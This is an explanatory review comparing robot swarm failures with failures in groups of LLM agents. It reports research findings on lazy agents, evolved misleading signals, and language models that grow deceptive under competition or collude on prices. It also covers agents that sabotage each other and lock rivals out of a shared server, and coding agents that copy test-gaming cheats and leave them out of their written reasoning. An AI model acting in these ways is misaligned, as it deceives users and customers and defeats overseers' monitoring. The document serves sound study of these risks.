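The team solved three fewer problems after joint training, and the prompt brought a gain of six. Differences this small could easily be chance, since a score near 75% on 500 problems has a margin of error of nearly 4 points. The full fix solved 17 more problems than the untrained team, which is more convincing but still modest. The change in influence is better evidence of laziness than the change in scores.

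The repaired team did only modestly better than a single agent trained on its own. Averaged over seven tests, the team scored about 3 points higher with the smaller model and 4 points higher with a model twice the size. On MATH500, the single agent scored 75.5% with the smaller model, about 3 points below the team. With the larger model, the single agent scored 80.6% and the team 80.4%.

To find out which parts of the fix mattered, the researchers removed one at a time and tested the smaller model on four other sets of problems.

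| Version | AIME 2024 | AMC 2023 | Gaokao 2023 | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fix | 20.0% | 62.5% | 65.2% | 52.3% |
| Still divides by turns | 13.3% | 55.0% | 63.6% | 47.9% |
| No credit for influence | 13.3% | 52.5% | 63.4% | 45.3% |
| No restarts | 16.7% | 57.5% | 63.9% | 50.6% |

Credit for influence mattered most, followed closely by the change to the formula. Some of the gaps look larger than they are because AIME has only 30 problems, so a drop from 20.0% to 13.3% is a difference of two problems. OlympiadBench, a larger test, gives the strongest evidence for this ranking.

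Extra feedback did not always help. When the researchers had another model score the reasoning in every turn, training collapsed after about 30 steps, which they attribute to reward hacking.

The laziness in ReMA only partly resembles that of Sunehag and colleagues' agents. In both cases the idle member still receives the shared reward, and giving members more individual credit helps. But a good teammate discouraged the maze agents from practising, whereas the explanation proposed in the LLM study is a formula that favours short exchanges. Nobody has tested whether discouragement also played a part there. Sharing one network helped in the corridor but did not prevent laziness in ReMA, because different prompts let the same weights learn to work in one role and do little in the other.

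### Rerunning a conversation

Few papers so far have studied how to divide credit within LLM teams. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of credit assignment for language models, lists 69 papers, six of which deal with multiple agents.

Li and colleagues applied the difference reward directly when training a "Thinker", which writes out some reasoning, and a "Solver", which reads it and answers. To credit the Thinker, they had the Solver answer the same question alone and subtracted that score from the team's. If the Solver succeeds either way, the Thinker gets no credit. They couldn't do the same for the Solver, because without it there is no answer to score.

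With a 7-billion-parameter model, the pair scored 74.4% on MATH500 before training, 75.4% after training with a shared reward and 77.6% with the difference reward. But on AMC 2023 the difference reward did worse than the shared one, scoring 45.0% against 57.5%, and each result comes from a single run. To check for laziness, the researchers removed the Thinker after training. The MATH500 score fell from 77.6% to 76.0%, so the Thinker contributed a little. The researchers also report that the Solver does better alone in some pairings, so a silent Thinker would help the team there.

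Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Trace Is the State*, object that removing an agent changes what the others read. The result measures the value of having the agent there at all, not the value of a particular message. They propose a method called C3, which takes advantage of something robots lack. If a team communicates only through text and records all of it, researchers can return to any point in the conversation and continue from there:

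1. Stop just before the message in question.
2. Have the agent write several alternative messages.
3. Let the rest of the team finish the task from each alternative, several times.
4. Credit each message with its average final score, minus the average for the other alternatives.

If one message leads to a correct answer in three of four runs and the alternatives lead to one in half of their runs, its credit is 0.75 − 0.50 = 0.25. With four runs per message, C3's rankings had a correlation of 0.69 with those from a separate set of 16 runs. The correlation was only 0.29 for a neural network trained to predict the value of each message. The method's guarantee doesn't hold if something outside the record affects the outcome, such as a website that changes between runs.

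Training with C3 brought a two-agent team to 82.8% on MATH500, compared with 74.5% for a method that gives every message in a run the same credit. These are averages over five training runs, so they are more reliable than the other LLM results. However, the agents could write at most 512 tokens (word fragments). When the limit was four times higher and the set of tests was partly different, C3's average lead over a second method, which predicts credit, shrank from about 5 points to about 1.

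### Weaker signals in longer records

These experiments all used small teams and short exchanges. In the survey that also examined Moonshot's reward, Zhang (not the Zhang who led the ReMA study) argues that shared credit becomes less informative as the team's record grows. If one final reward covers 1,000 messages and tool calls instead of ten, each typically accounts for less of the outcome, and its effect is harder to tell from noise. Researchers had already seen this dilution in large groups of simulated agents. Zhang argues the point informally, without proving it or estimating how quickly the credit becomes less informative.

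Measurements by Chen and colleagues partly support this claim. They reran teams with alternative opening messages, split the reruns into two halves, and checked whether the messages ranked in the same order in both. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.64 in a chain of two agents, 0.15 in a chain of five and 0.01 in a chain of ten. The number of runs per message stayed the same, and noise explained little of the decline. In the longest chain, the choice of opening message made almost no difference to the final answer.

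Even accurate credit would give the first agent in such a chain very little to learn from. But length isn't the only factor, since a four-turn workflow scored 0.46 and a three-agent chain scored only 0.16. The tests also covered only opening messages, and later messages may matter more.

Zhang notes that most academic experiments train on runs of up to about 100 steps, while Moonshot reports runs of up to 1,500. Methods that divide credit well in those experiments may therefore do worse on runs that long.

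## Robots that evolved to mislead each other about food

Rewarding each robot for its own results removes the benefit of idling, but it can turn the robots in a swarm into rivals. A signal that helps the group may then harm its sender, and evolution may replace it with one that misleads. The failure is collective because a signal can only mislead if other robots respond to it.

*Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots* (Floreano, Mitri and colleagues, 2007) describes simulated colonies of ten robots that evolved to mislead each other about food. Each colony foraged in an arena three metres square, with food near one corner and poison near the opposite one. Both gave off red light that robots could see from anywhere in the arena. A robot could tell them apart only by driving onto the paper disc underneath, which was grey for food and black for poison. Each robot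 could also light up a blue ring around its body, without penalty, and see the blue light of the others.

In each one-minute trial, a robot gained a point for every twentieth of a second it spent at the food and lost one for every twentieth of a second it spent at the poison. Only eight of the ten robots could feed at once, and they sometimes pushed each other away. A robot that revealed where the food was therefore helped its colony but risked losing its own place.

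### Four ways to breed a colony

The controller was a neural network with ten inputs, three outputs and 30 connections. Two outputs drove the robot's tracks and the third switched the blue light on or off. The connection strengths started random, and Floreano and colleagues bred 100 colonies at a time for 500 generations.

The team varied how closely related the robots in a colony were and how robots were selected. Each colony contained either clones with identical genomes or unrelated robots grouped at random. Selection kept either the best 200 of the 1,000 robots, regardless of colony, or all the robots in the best 20 colonies, a method called colony-level selection. The team ran each of the four combinations 20 times from new random genomes, and repeated everything with the blue lights disabled.

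| Colony members | What selection kept | Signals that evolved | Effect of the lights on the colony's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clones | Best colonies | Light near the food (12 runs) or near the poison (8 runs) | Higher |
| Clones | Best robots | Light near the food or near the poison | Higher |
| Unrelated | Best colonies | Light near the food or near the poison | Higher |
| Unrelated | Best robots | Light mostly away from the food | Lower |

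Mitri (2009), one of the researchers, reports in the thesis *The Evolution of Communication in Robot Societies* that the lights raised average scores by 7% to 17% where they helped. Among unrelated robots selected individually, the lights lowered the average by 4.7%, so these colonies would have done better if their members could not signal.

### How an honest by-product became misleading

In all 20 runs with unrelated, individually selected robots, the robots tended to shine their lights when they were far from the food. Yet in 17 of those runs, they were still attracted to blue light. Floreano and colleagues suggested that the attraction dated from an earlier stage, when the light had been a useful guide:

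1. Untrained robots switch their lights on and off at random, wherever they are.
2. Robots evolve to find the food and stay there. Their lights still come on at random, but so many robots gather at the food that it becomes the bluest place in the arena.
3. Robots that drive toward blue light find the food sooner, so selection favours them.
4. A robot that shines its light at the food now attracts rivals to its own feeding place, so selection favours robots that go dark there.
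5. Blue light now comes more often from robots that are not feeding, but many robots still approach it.

Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2009) tested this account in *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests*. They again bred 100 groups of ten unrelated robots for 500 generations in 20 separate runs, selecting robots individually. The networks now had 33 connections.

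In one experiment, the researchers forced every light to come on at random half the time. After the second generation, blue light was always brighter near the food than elsewhere, and after the ninth, robots were reliably attracted to the light. No robot had evolved to signal, so the useful information was only a by-product of where the robots gathered.

In the other experiment, the use of the light could evolve. To measure how much the light revealed, Mitri and colleagues divided each robot's view into four quarters and ranked them by how much blue light they contained. If *p*<sub>q</sub> is the share of the time that the food lay in the quarter ranked *q*, the information in the light is

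$$I = \frac{H_{\max}-H}{H_{\max}}, \qquad H=-\sum_{q=1}^{4}p_q\ln p_q, \qquad H_{\max}=\ln 4$$

The index is 0 if the light provides no information about where the food is and 1 if it always reveals the food's direction. The index peaked at 0.12 in generation 16. A robot would get that value if the food lay in the bluest quarter 52% of the time and in each of the others 16% of the time.

After that peak, the robots began to conceal where the food was. They used their lights less everywhere, but the drop was greatest near the food. From generation 22, the light revealed less than random flashing did, and after generation 52, robots were much less likely to use their lights at the food than at the poison.

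### Why the robots never went completely dark

The information never fell to zero, and robots remained slightly attracted to blue light to the end. Mitri and colleagues explain that when the light reveals little, other robots respond to it less, so a robot that shines its light at the food attracts fewer rivals and loses less. Eventually selection becomes too weak to remove the mutations that keep switching lights back on.

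As a result, robots in the same population behaved very differently. In the last ten generations, 61.5% never used their lights near the food, but 11.2% had them on more than half the time there. About a third of the robots avoided blue light, while another third were more than twice as attracted to it as the average robot.

The evidence for this explanation is suggestive. Selection against lights near the food was stronger when robots were more attracted to blue, as the explanation predicts, but the average correlation was only 0.13 and significant in 11 of the 20 runs. In another experiment, the researchers cut the mutation rate a hundredfold halfway through. Robots then used their lights a third less near the food, but the light revealed just as much about where the food was. This was because fewer harmful mutations meant that more robots found the food and gathered there.

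The lights lowered the average score by 4.7%, which Mitri's thesis attributes to the 2.3% of robots that were strongly attracted to blue light or strongly repelled by it and scored almost nothing. But even if these robots had scored zero, they would have lowered the average by only about 2.3%, so they account for roughly half of the loss.

### Is it deception?

Floreano and colleagues called the signals deceptive. Mitri revised this in a thesis two years later, concluding that the "robots did not evolve to deceive each other" but concealed information. Mitri calls a signal deceptive if the robots that receive it do worse than they would without perceiving it, and unreliable if they do worse than they would with a random signal.

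The 4.7% loss seems to meet the stricter test, since the colonies did better without lights. But the highest-scoring robots were slightly attracted to blue light, so following it a little did no harm. The remaining signal still pointed weakly toward the food. The later evidence therefore fits concealment better than lying.

Neither definition requires an intention to deceive, and these robots could not have had one. A network with 30 connections cannot represent what another robot believes. Its only memory is a trace of recent contact with food or poison, which halves in about 0.7 seconds. Selection kept the networks whose lights happened to be off at the right moment. "Misleading" is a safer word than "deceptive" because it describes the signal's effect on other robots without implying a motive.

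### How relatedness and colony-level selection kept signals honest

Either grouping clones together or selecting whole colonies was enough to prevent the misleading signals. Among clones, a robot that attracts others to the food may lose its own place, but the robots that benefit carry the same genome. Biologists call this kin selection. Under colony-level selection, robots are chosen to breed based on their colony's average performance, so a robot's chance of breeding doesn't fall when a neighbour takes its place at the food.

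Mitri's thesis then tested intermediate degrees of relatedness, using groups of eight robots selected individually. Relatedness is the chance that two members of a group are clones of each other. In a group of seven clones and one outsider, for example, 21 of the 28 pairs are clones, so relatedness is 0.75.

Scores rose with relatedness up to 0.75 and then levelled off, so one outsider in eight did no measurable harm. The light also became a more reliable guide to the food as relatedness rose. When Mitri made the robots blind to blue light, relatedness no longer had a significant effect on their scores, which suggests that it had helped mainly by improving the signals.

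Robots at the five levels of relatedness did not differ significantly in how often they used their lights. Related robots lit up more often at the food and less often elsewhere, so the total stayed about the same, and counting signals would not have shown which groups were honest.

### Colonies that settled on the worse signal

Clones selected by colony did best overall, but eight of their 20 runs evolved the less effective of two honest signalling systems. In 12 runs the robots shone their lights at the food and approached blue light. In the other eight they shone their lights at the poison, and in seven of those they avoided blue light. Colonies that signalled food scored 259.6 on average, while those that signalled poison scored 197.0, or 24% less.

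Floreano and colleagues suggest that a food signal works better because a feeding robot stays put and can keep its light on. The robot's blue light is also easy to see when the crowd around the food blocks the food's red light.

None of the eight runs switched to the better signal in the last 200 generations. The table shows why a gradual change is difficult.

| | Robots approach blue light | Robots avoid blue light |
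|---|---|---|
| **Lights on at the food** | They gather at the food (259.6) | They stay away from the food |
| **Lights on at the poison** | They gather at the poison | They stay away from the poison (197.0) |

To switch from signaling poison to signaling food, a colony has to change both where its robots use their lights and how they respond to them. A mutation that changes only one sends robots to the poison or away from the food, so selection removes it. The colony is stuck at a local optimum, like Gomes and colleagues' robots that stayed motionless at the charging station.

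The poison signal may have helped the robots very little. A rough estimate from the published averages is that clones selected by colony would have scored between 200 and 220 with their lights disabled, which is no worse than the colonies that signalled poison. This suggests that an honest and stable signal can still be nearly useless.

Poison signalling was easier to abandon when robots did it less often. Poison-signalling clones selected by colony used their lights 82.3% of the time they were at the poison, compared with 18.3% for clones selected individually and 24.0% for unrelated robots selected by colony. Across the latter two treatments, four runs switched to signalling food late in evolution.

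Increasing relatedness cannot solve this problem, because it occurred among clones. In simulation, a designer can start again from new random genomes and keep the best result. If 40% of runs settle on the poison signal, the chance that three separate runs all do so is about 6%. Restarting is harder once robots are in use, because new robots have to understand the ones already deployed.

### Why unrelated colonies foraged worst in the dark

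Colony-level selection also had a drawback for unrelated robots. With the lights disabled, unrelated robots selected by colony foraged worst, while clones selected by colony foraged best. Both kinds of individually selected robots came in between, with no clear difference between them. Floreano and colleagues attribute this ranking to "selection efficiency" without elaborating, but the breeding procedure may explain it.

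When selection picks the best colonies of unrelated robots, it keeps poor foragers that happened to have good companions and discards good foragers that had bad ones. Suppose that the robots' abilities follow a bell curve with standard deviation *σ*, and that scores reflect ability exactly. The average ability of the selected robots then exceeds the population's average by

$$1.40\,\sigma \ \text{ if selection keeps the best 20\% of robots}, \qquad 1.40\,\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{10}}\approx 0.44\,\sigma \ \text{ if it keeps the best 20\% of colonies}$$

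The second figure is smaller because the averages of groups of ten random robots differ much less than individual robots do. Colony-level selection therefore makes less than a third as much progress per generation. The same credit assignment problem slows learning from a team reward.

Clones avoid the problem because all ten members have the same genome. The colony's score averages ten measurements of one controller, so it is more reliable than the score of a single robot, which may have started close to the food.

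*Genetic Team Composition and Level of Selection in the Evolution of Cooperation* (Waibel, Keller and Floreano, 2009) compared the same four combinations on a simulated foraging task and found that the best one depended on how much cooperation the task required.

### Language models that compete for customers and votes

Competition can also make language models more misleading. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. The models worked from real product descriptions, candidates' biographies and news articles, and were told to stay truthful. For each item, a model wrote two versions, and 20 readers simulated by GPT-4o-mini chose between them. Training reinforced the version most readers preferred. In one variant, the model also learned to predict the readers' comments.

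GPT-4o then checked the messages for problems. The table shows the share it flagged before and after training with the readers' comments.

| Problem | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | 0.9% | 1.3% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Disinformation in campaign statements | 5.7% | 7.2% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Populist rhetoric in campaign statements | 26.7% | 29.9% | 23.0% | 25.0% |
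| Disinformation in social media posts | 1.7% | 4.8% | 7.8% | 5.5% |
| Encouragement of unsafe behaviour in posts | 1.6% | 1.9% | 1.0% | 1.4% |

Nine of the ten rates rose, but most of the changes were small. El and Zou report in their abstract a 14% rise in deceptive marketing alongside a 6.3% increase in sales. The 14% is Llama's rise from 2.3% to 2.6%, or about three more pitches in a test of 1,024, and the sales figure comes from the other training variant. Most strikingly, Qwen's disinformation on social media nearly tripled, but Llama's fell.

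The results also depended on how El and Zou described the simulated readers. When they used age, income and similar traits instead of biographies, misrepresentation and populism still rose, but disinformation in campaign statements did not change on average and unsafe encouragement fell slightly. The evidence for improved persuasion was stronger, since human participants preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons.

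As blue light became less informative, the robots evolved to respond to it less, which limited how much a rival could gain by hiding the food. El and Zou's simulated readers, by contrast, never learned whether a product matched its description, so a model could mislead them without losing their trust.

In *Evolving Deception* (2026), Ying, Dai and colleagues had six models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, bid for contracts in 50 invented scenarios. Each bidder knew its true abilities, but the client, played by GPT-4o, saw only the bids. After a session, each bidder reviewed what had happened and rewrote its strategy. When the instructions did not mention deception, the share of turns containing a false claim rose from 36–64%, depending on the model, to 48–78%. Win rates rose from at most 10% to 20–48%.

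The models had already made at least one false claim in 84% to 94% of sessions before any revision, so competition did not create the dishonesty here. Ying and colleagues call deception an evolutionarily stable strategy, but they allowed only one revision, which is too few to show stability. When they told the bidders to develop honest strategies, Gemini won every contract and put false claims in fewer of its turns, but the number of false claims per session, as the paper measured it, went up.

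Resources can have a similar effect to contracts. *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026) had agents in a sustainability game announce what they would do next and compared this with what they did. The announcements were false 44% of the time when agents had no permission to lie and 65% of the time when they did. This measure would also count an agent that changed its mind as lying.

A language model can often state the truth when asked, which a network with 30 connections can't do, so researchers can test whether the model knows that a claim is false. Without this test, a study may mistake ignorance for dishonesty. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) proposes a benchmark that applies such a test before it counts an answer as deceptive.

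### Language models that settle on arbitrary conventions

Groups of language models can also settle on a convention and keep using it, as the robots did with their signals. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) repeatedly paired 24 copies of one model at random. Each partner picked one of ten letters at the same time as the other. Each gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. An agent saw only its own last five meetings, and its prompt did not mention a larger group.

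With three of the four models tested, the whole group agreed on one letter within about 15 rounds, and the fourth took longer. All the letters earned the same reward, but groups settled on some much more often than others, even when single agents had shown no preference. For example, when Llama 3.1 agents could choose only between Q and M, 50.8% picked M at first. By their third meeting, about 56% did, because the agents responded differently to equivalent histories of Qs and Ms. Testing one agent at the start would have missed this bias.

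Critics objected that such results could be data leakage, in which a model repeats something from its training data. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) cites this group bias as evidence of a real collective effect. Agreement is less certain when agents can't all interact with each other. In *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus* (2026), agents interacted over networks, and only a minority of runs reached a single convention within about 200 rounds.

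Ashery and colleagues tested how firmly a group held its convention by adding agents that always used a different letter. These agents had to make up between 2% and 67% of the group to convert the rest, depending on the model and the letters. In *Indirect tipping*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) found that the share needed can be far larger in one direction than the other. In groups of DeepSeek agents, 3% could convert the others from one word to another, but converting them back took more than 63%.

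Flint and colleagues also found that a group could sometimes switch conventions by way of a third when it could not switch directly, although fewer than 10% of two-step routes reduced the total number of committed agents needed. An intermediate convention might also help a group abandon a bad one, but the researchers did not test this because all their conventions earned equal rewards. The robots' poison signal, by contrast, persisted even though it was worse than the alternative. The experiments with language models show that they can get locked in to a convention, but not that they would stay locked in to one that lowered their score.

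### What takes the place of relatedness among copies

Copies of one language model share all their weights, as cloned robots share a genome, but shared weights alone do not give them the same interests. The cloned robots signalled honestly because of how their success was measured during selection, and El and Zou measured success differently in their training.

When cloned robots are selected individually, a genome that makes them hide food from one another leaves fewer of them scoring well, so fewer copies of it survive. In El and Zou's training, by contrast, both versions of a message came from the same model and exactly one won, so the model lost nothing when a misleading version beat an honest one. The misleading messages harmed their readers, whose interests were not part of the reward.

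A shared reward therefore seems a better equivalent of relatedness than shared weights. Ashery and colleagues' agents cooperated readily, and they shared a reward because both partners gained or lost together. Two copies of the same model negotiating for a buyer and a seller have opposing goals, even though their weights are identical.

The robot experiment could be repeated with language models to test whether its results carry over. Each team would contain either copies of one model or different models, and training would reward either each agent individually or the team as a whole. The task would allow the team's total score to rise or fall. If the robot results hold for language models, only different models rewarded individually would learn to mislead each other.

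## Failures recorded in groups of LLM agents

The comparisons so far all start from a robot failure, so they miss failures not seen in robots. Studies of LLM agents show a wider range of failures. An engineer who knew the robot cases would have expected some of them, but many come from instructions, language and missing checks, which matter little in a swarm of simple robots.

### What went wrong in 1,642 runs

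*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) classifies and counts failures in seven existing systems that handle tasks such as programming and mathematics. The researchers collected 1,642 traces, which are full records of what a team of agents wrote and did. Human experts studied 150 traces and sorted the failures into 14 types. When the experts labelled the same traces separately, their agreement was 0.88 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. An LLM then used the definitions of these types to label the whole collection.

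| Group of failures | Share | Most common types |
|---|---|---|
| System design | 44.2% | Repeating finished steps (15.7%), not knowing when to stop (12.4%), ignoring the task's requirements (11.8%) |
| Misalignment between agents | 32.3% | Acting against one's own reasoning (13.2%), drifting off the task (7.4%), not asking for clarification (6.8%) |
| Checking the work | 23.5% | Checking wrongly (9.1%), checking too little or not at all (8.2%), stopping too early (6.2%) |

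*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* counts every failure in a team, whether or not the team caused it. Many of these are not collective failures, because a single agent can also repeat a step or ignore an instruction.

A few of these failure types have precedents in robot swarms. Winfield and colleagues' robots could not tell when their pile was finished, much like agents that don't know when to stop. Weak checking has a looser precedent in the healthy robots that never tested whether a half-broken neighbour could still move. Those robots needed only a test for movement, whereas an agent that reviews a program has to understand what the program is for. In one of the Berkeley traces, a team of agents wrote a chess game, and its reviewers confirmed that the code compiled but did not test it against the rules of chess.

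Other types depend on how developers connect the agents. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) points out that three of the 14 types (repeating steps, losing the conversation's history and restarting the conversation) arise only when agents share one process. These three make up about a fifth of the Berkeley failures. They have no equivalent when each agent keeps its own context, as each robot in a swarm does.

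The 14 types include neither deadlock nor crowding, probably because most of the seven systems give agents fixed roles and pass work in a set order. Agents therefore seldom need the same thing at the same time.

Cemri and colleagues tried two remedies on ChatDev, a system whose agents play the staff of a software company. ChatDev originally succeeded on 25.0% of a set of programming tasks. Clearer role instructions raised this to 34.4%. A new workflow, which ended only when a senior agent confirmed that the team had dealt with every review, raised it to 40.6%. In DPBench, by contrast, one added paragraph stopped Gemini's deadlocks altogether. A rule can remove the single cause of a deadlock, but ChatDev's failures had many causes.

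### Eighty agents and one game

In August 2026, Anthropic described a series of experiments on groups of its Claude models. In one, agents searched 15 open-source projects for security flaws, a task that needs little coordination because each agent can look in a different place. Anthropic gave 45 agents the same prompt, a shared forum and a virtual computer each, and asked them to review one another's findings. A separate agent decided which findings were valid and new.

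With Mythos Preview, the group found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens. Agents that worked alone on assigned parts of the code found 21 using 6.5 million, or about a third as many per token. But roughly half of the flaws the group found were outside the parts assigned to the lone agents, and Anthropic judged the two methods comparable within those parts. The two methods found only 12 flaws in common. The agents in the group also built their own tools and specialized in different kinds of flaw, although they all had the same prompt.

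Writing one program together was much harder. Anthropic asked groups of 10 to 80 agents to spend 12 hours building a text-based fantasy game for the web. It tested five models with three prompts. One prompt just told the agents to form teams, another listed the teams to form, and the third made one agent chief executive. The prompts made little difference, and every game was bad. The games did not run at human speed, and people could not make sense of the controls.

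The models differed in how they worked together. Agents proposed changes to the shared program through pull requests, and larger groups accepted a smaller share of them. In groups of 80, agents running on the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 opened 876 and 980 pull requests but closed few of them. The proposals often conflicted, and the agents then abandoned them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents got most of their changes accepted, but mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 agents shared files and still got their changes accepted.

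One could have predicted the older models' decline from the robot results. The agents had to put all their changes into one program, just as foraging robots all have to return to one home, so agents in larger groups interfered with each other more. Keeping to separate files prevents conflicts, as spreading out over an open floor does for robots, but the parts of a game also have to fit together.

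Agents may ignore the means they have to coordinate. Cursor's *self driving codebases* describes a tool that let an agent explicitly wait for another agent's work, but the agents rarely used it.

### Copies that make the same choice

In an early version of the game experiment, 30 agents running the same model started at the same time, and 18 created a branch, a separate line of work on the code, named "mvp-game-loop". In a fiction workshop where Anthropic had set no subject, agents in several runs gave their first story the same title. When Anthropic asked each agent in another group to build something impressive, more than half chose one of two projects. Agents with similar projects ran into similar problems, although they could have warned one another.

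Such agreement did more damage when the agents shared a scarce resource. Anthropic had agents manage queues of jobs for a system with limited capacity. With no other way to coordinate, the agents wrote programs that tried to submit their jobs up to 30 times a second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, of which the system accepted 117.

This is the failure that the robot cases predict best. Members that follow the same rule in the same situation all try to take the same thing at once, such as a fork, a doorway or a place in a queue. The robots' rules covered only a few movements, but copies of a language model can also make the same plans, choose the same names and have the same preferences.

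A larger group provides less protection against errors when its members tend to make the same ones. If, hypothetically, each reviewer misses a certain kind of bug 20% of the time, five reviewers who err independently would all miss it in 0.03% of cases (0.2<sup>5</sup>), but five copies with the same blind spot could all miss it in nearly 20%. Bjerknes and Winfield's reliability formula also assumed independent failures, which is a safer assumption for worn-out motors than for copies of one model.

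Anthropic expects agents in ordinary use to vary more than those in its test groups did, because they will have different histories and will not all be Claude models.

### Sellers that fixed their prices

Anthropic also tested agents in a market. Three to eight agents paid the same wholesale price for their goods, and each tried to maximize its own profit. In theory, sellers in this position undercut one another until little profit remains. When the agents had a private channel, they began colluding almost immediately and had agreed on minimum prices by the third round. After Anthropic removed all direct channels, the agents still matched prices to the penny by reading the public listings.

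Floreano and colleagues' robots, which also competed individually, evolved to conceal information from their rivals. When one robot lost its place at the food, another took it, so rivals had nothing to gain by cooperating, whereas the sellers could all profit from high prices at their customers' expense. Whether competing agents hide things from one another or collude therefore depends partly on whether they can gain together.

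Agents don't always find the arrangement that would benefit them all. Anthropic had agents play repeated rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting (betraying the other), but both do badly if both defect. The agents could communicate, yet they all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time, which lowered everyone's reward.

### Believing a liar and ignoring a witness

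Anthropic tested whether agents notice lies by having one agent make 10 to 15 decisions, such as which route to take, using reports from four scripted scouts, one of which lied at a fixed rate. The scouts' reports overlapped, so a false report would eventually contradict an honest one, but Anthropic did not tell the agent that any scout might be unreliable. As the rate of lying increased, accuracy fell to 0.62 for the Sonnet models but stayed near 0.85 for Mythos 5. The agents that did badly resemble the working robots around a partly broken one, because they kept relying on a source without testing it.

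A second experiment tested the opposite skill, giving weight to what only one member knows. Groups of four agents discussed a choice between two options, such as two candidates for a job, and then voted. The facts that all four knew favoured the wrong option, while facts known to individual members favoured the right one. Anthropic ran 400 episodes for each model. Groups running on Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, compared with 17% to 36% for groups on the other models. A single agent with all the facts was almost always right.

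Most of these groups were right less than half the time. They had the necessary facts between them, but either the members who knew those facts did not press them or the others did not change their minds. Nobody would have predicted this failure from the seven robot cases, because none of those robots had to argue for a fact that contradicted what the rest believed. Making agents more sceptical would help against the lying scout but could make this failure worse. Anthropic argues that agents need something like courts and reputations, which help people decide whom to trust in a particular case.

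### Three agents with incompatible orders

In another experiment, Anthropic gave three copies of one model access to the same server and told each to rewrite its program in a different programming language. The agents did not know about one another at first. With every model tested, they soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They sabotaged one another's work, protected their own, and sometimes disguised what they were doing. In many runs, one agent ended the conflict by locking the others out. In other runs, some agents gave up.

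Anthropic ran 120 episodes per model. Most episodes with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled, while 98% of episodes with Mythos 5 ended in a truce. The agents typically reached a truce by leaving messages to explain their conflicting instructions, apologize and ask for a person to decide. However, Mythos-class models often locked the other agents out before making peace.

In several Mythos 5 episodes, the agents called a truce by agreeing to keep whichever version of the program ran fastest. The agent working in the Rust language looked for measures that would seem neutral but favour Rust. The agents that lost accepted the result and so abandoned their users' instructions.

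The three agents kept undoing each other's work, as in livelock, but the cause was that their instructions conflicted. The program could be in only one of the languages, so the agents could not all succeed in any order, and someone had to decide which instruction should stand. A turn-taking rule would not have solved this, although it can help two deadlocked robots, which can both reach their goals if one moves aside.

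Anthropic concludes that coordination does not emerge naturally from greater intelligence, but its results are more mixed. Mythos 5 handled the lying scout, the hidden facts and the conflicting orders much better than the older models, though no model built a good game. The experiments used only Claude models, and several of the examples of identical choices come from single runs.

### A shortcut that spread between colleagues

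*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested whether coding agents learn to cheat from other agents. Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that no correct solution could pass. Agents had instructions not to tailor code to particular tests and to report any task they could not complete. An agent counted as cheating if it made the faulty test pass, for instance by returning the wrong answer the test expected. About 80% of the 20,111 agents ran on OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna.

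When Vaid's agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 and 16 that shared a file of everyone's earlier submissions, each labelled with whether it had passed the tests and been accepted. Among agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

That gap probably exaggerates the influence of the example, because the agents that saw a cheat were not chosen at random. A problem that led one agent to cheat in the first round would probably have led its teammates to cheat later even without an example. Vaid planted the cheats in later experiments, which allows a fairer comparison.

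| Model | No accepted cheat in the file | One accepted cheat | Three accepted cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

The effect remains large. Agents can also start cheating without an example. When lone gpt-5.6-luna agents were told in one sentence that code which passed the visible tests would be accepted, 30 of 68 cheated. Without that sentence, only 4 of 68 agents with an empty file did so.

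Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in Vaid's experiments, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. This may not hold for other Claude models or other tests. Vaid notes that *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.7 copied such cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did. In that study, an agent's written reasoning sometimes left out the cheat or presented it as legitimate, so a monitor that read only the reasoning could miss it.

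Cheats spread even after a reviewer rejected them. When Vaid had an AI reviewer read the submissions, it approved only one of 172 cheats. Yet 59 of the 172 agents that were then shown a cheat, nearly always labelled as rejected, went on to cheat. When the cheat was labelled as accepted, adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut cheating from 96% to 68%. Vaid suggests that agents take the label as permission to cheat and learn how to do it from the code, which would explain why reversing the acceptance only partly reduced cheating.

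Warnings in the team's chat worked better if the file had not already labelled the cheat as accepted. With one cheater and no labels, 61 of 80 agents cheated. The number fell to 12 after an honest agent posted a warning and to 2 after a second warning. When the file already labelled the cheat as accepted, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents in which each agent saw the code of six neighbours and one planted agent always cheated. On the first of two problems, where honest agents posted no warnings, the share of cheaters reached 30% after three more rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, and the rest 2%. On the second problem, none of the 3,055 other agents cheated, so whether a shortcut spreads also depends on the task.

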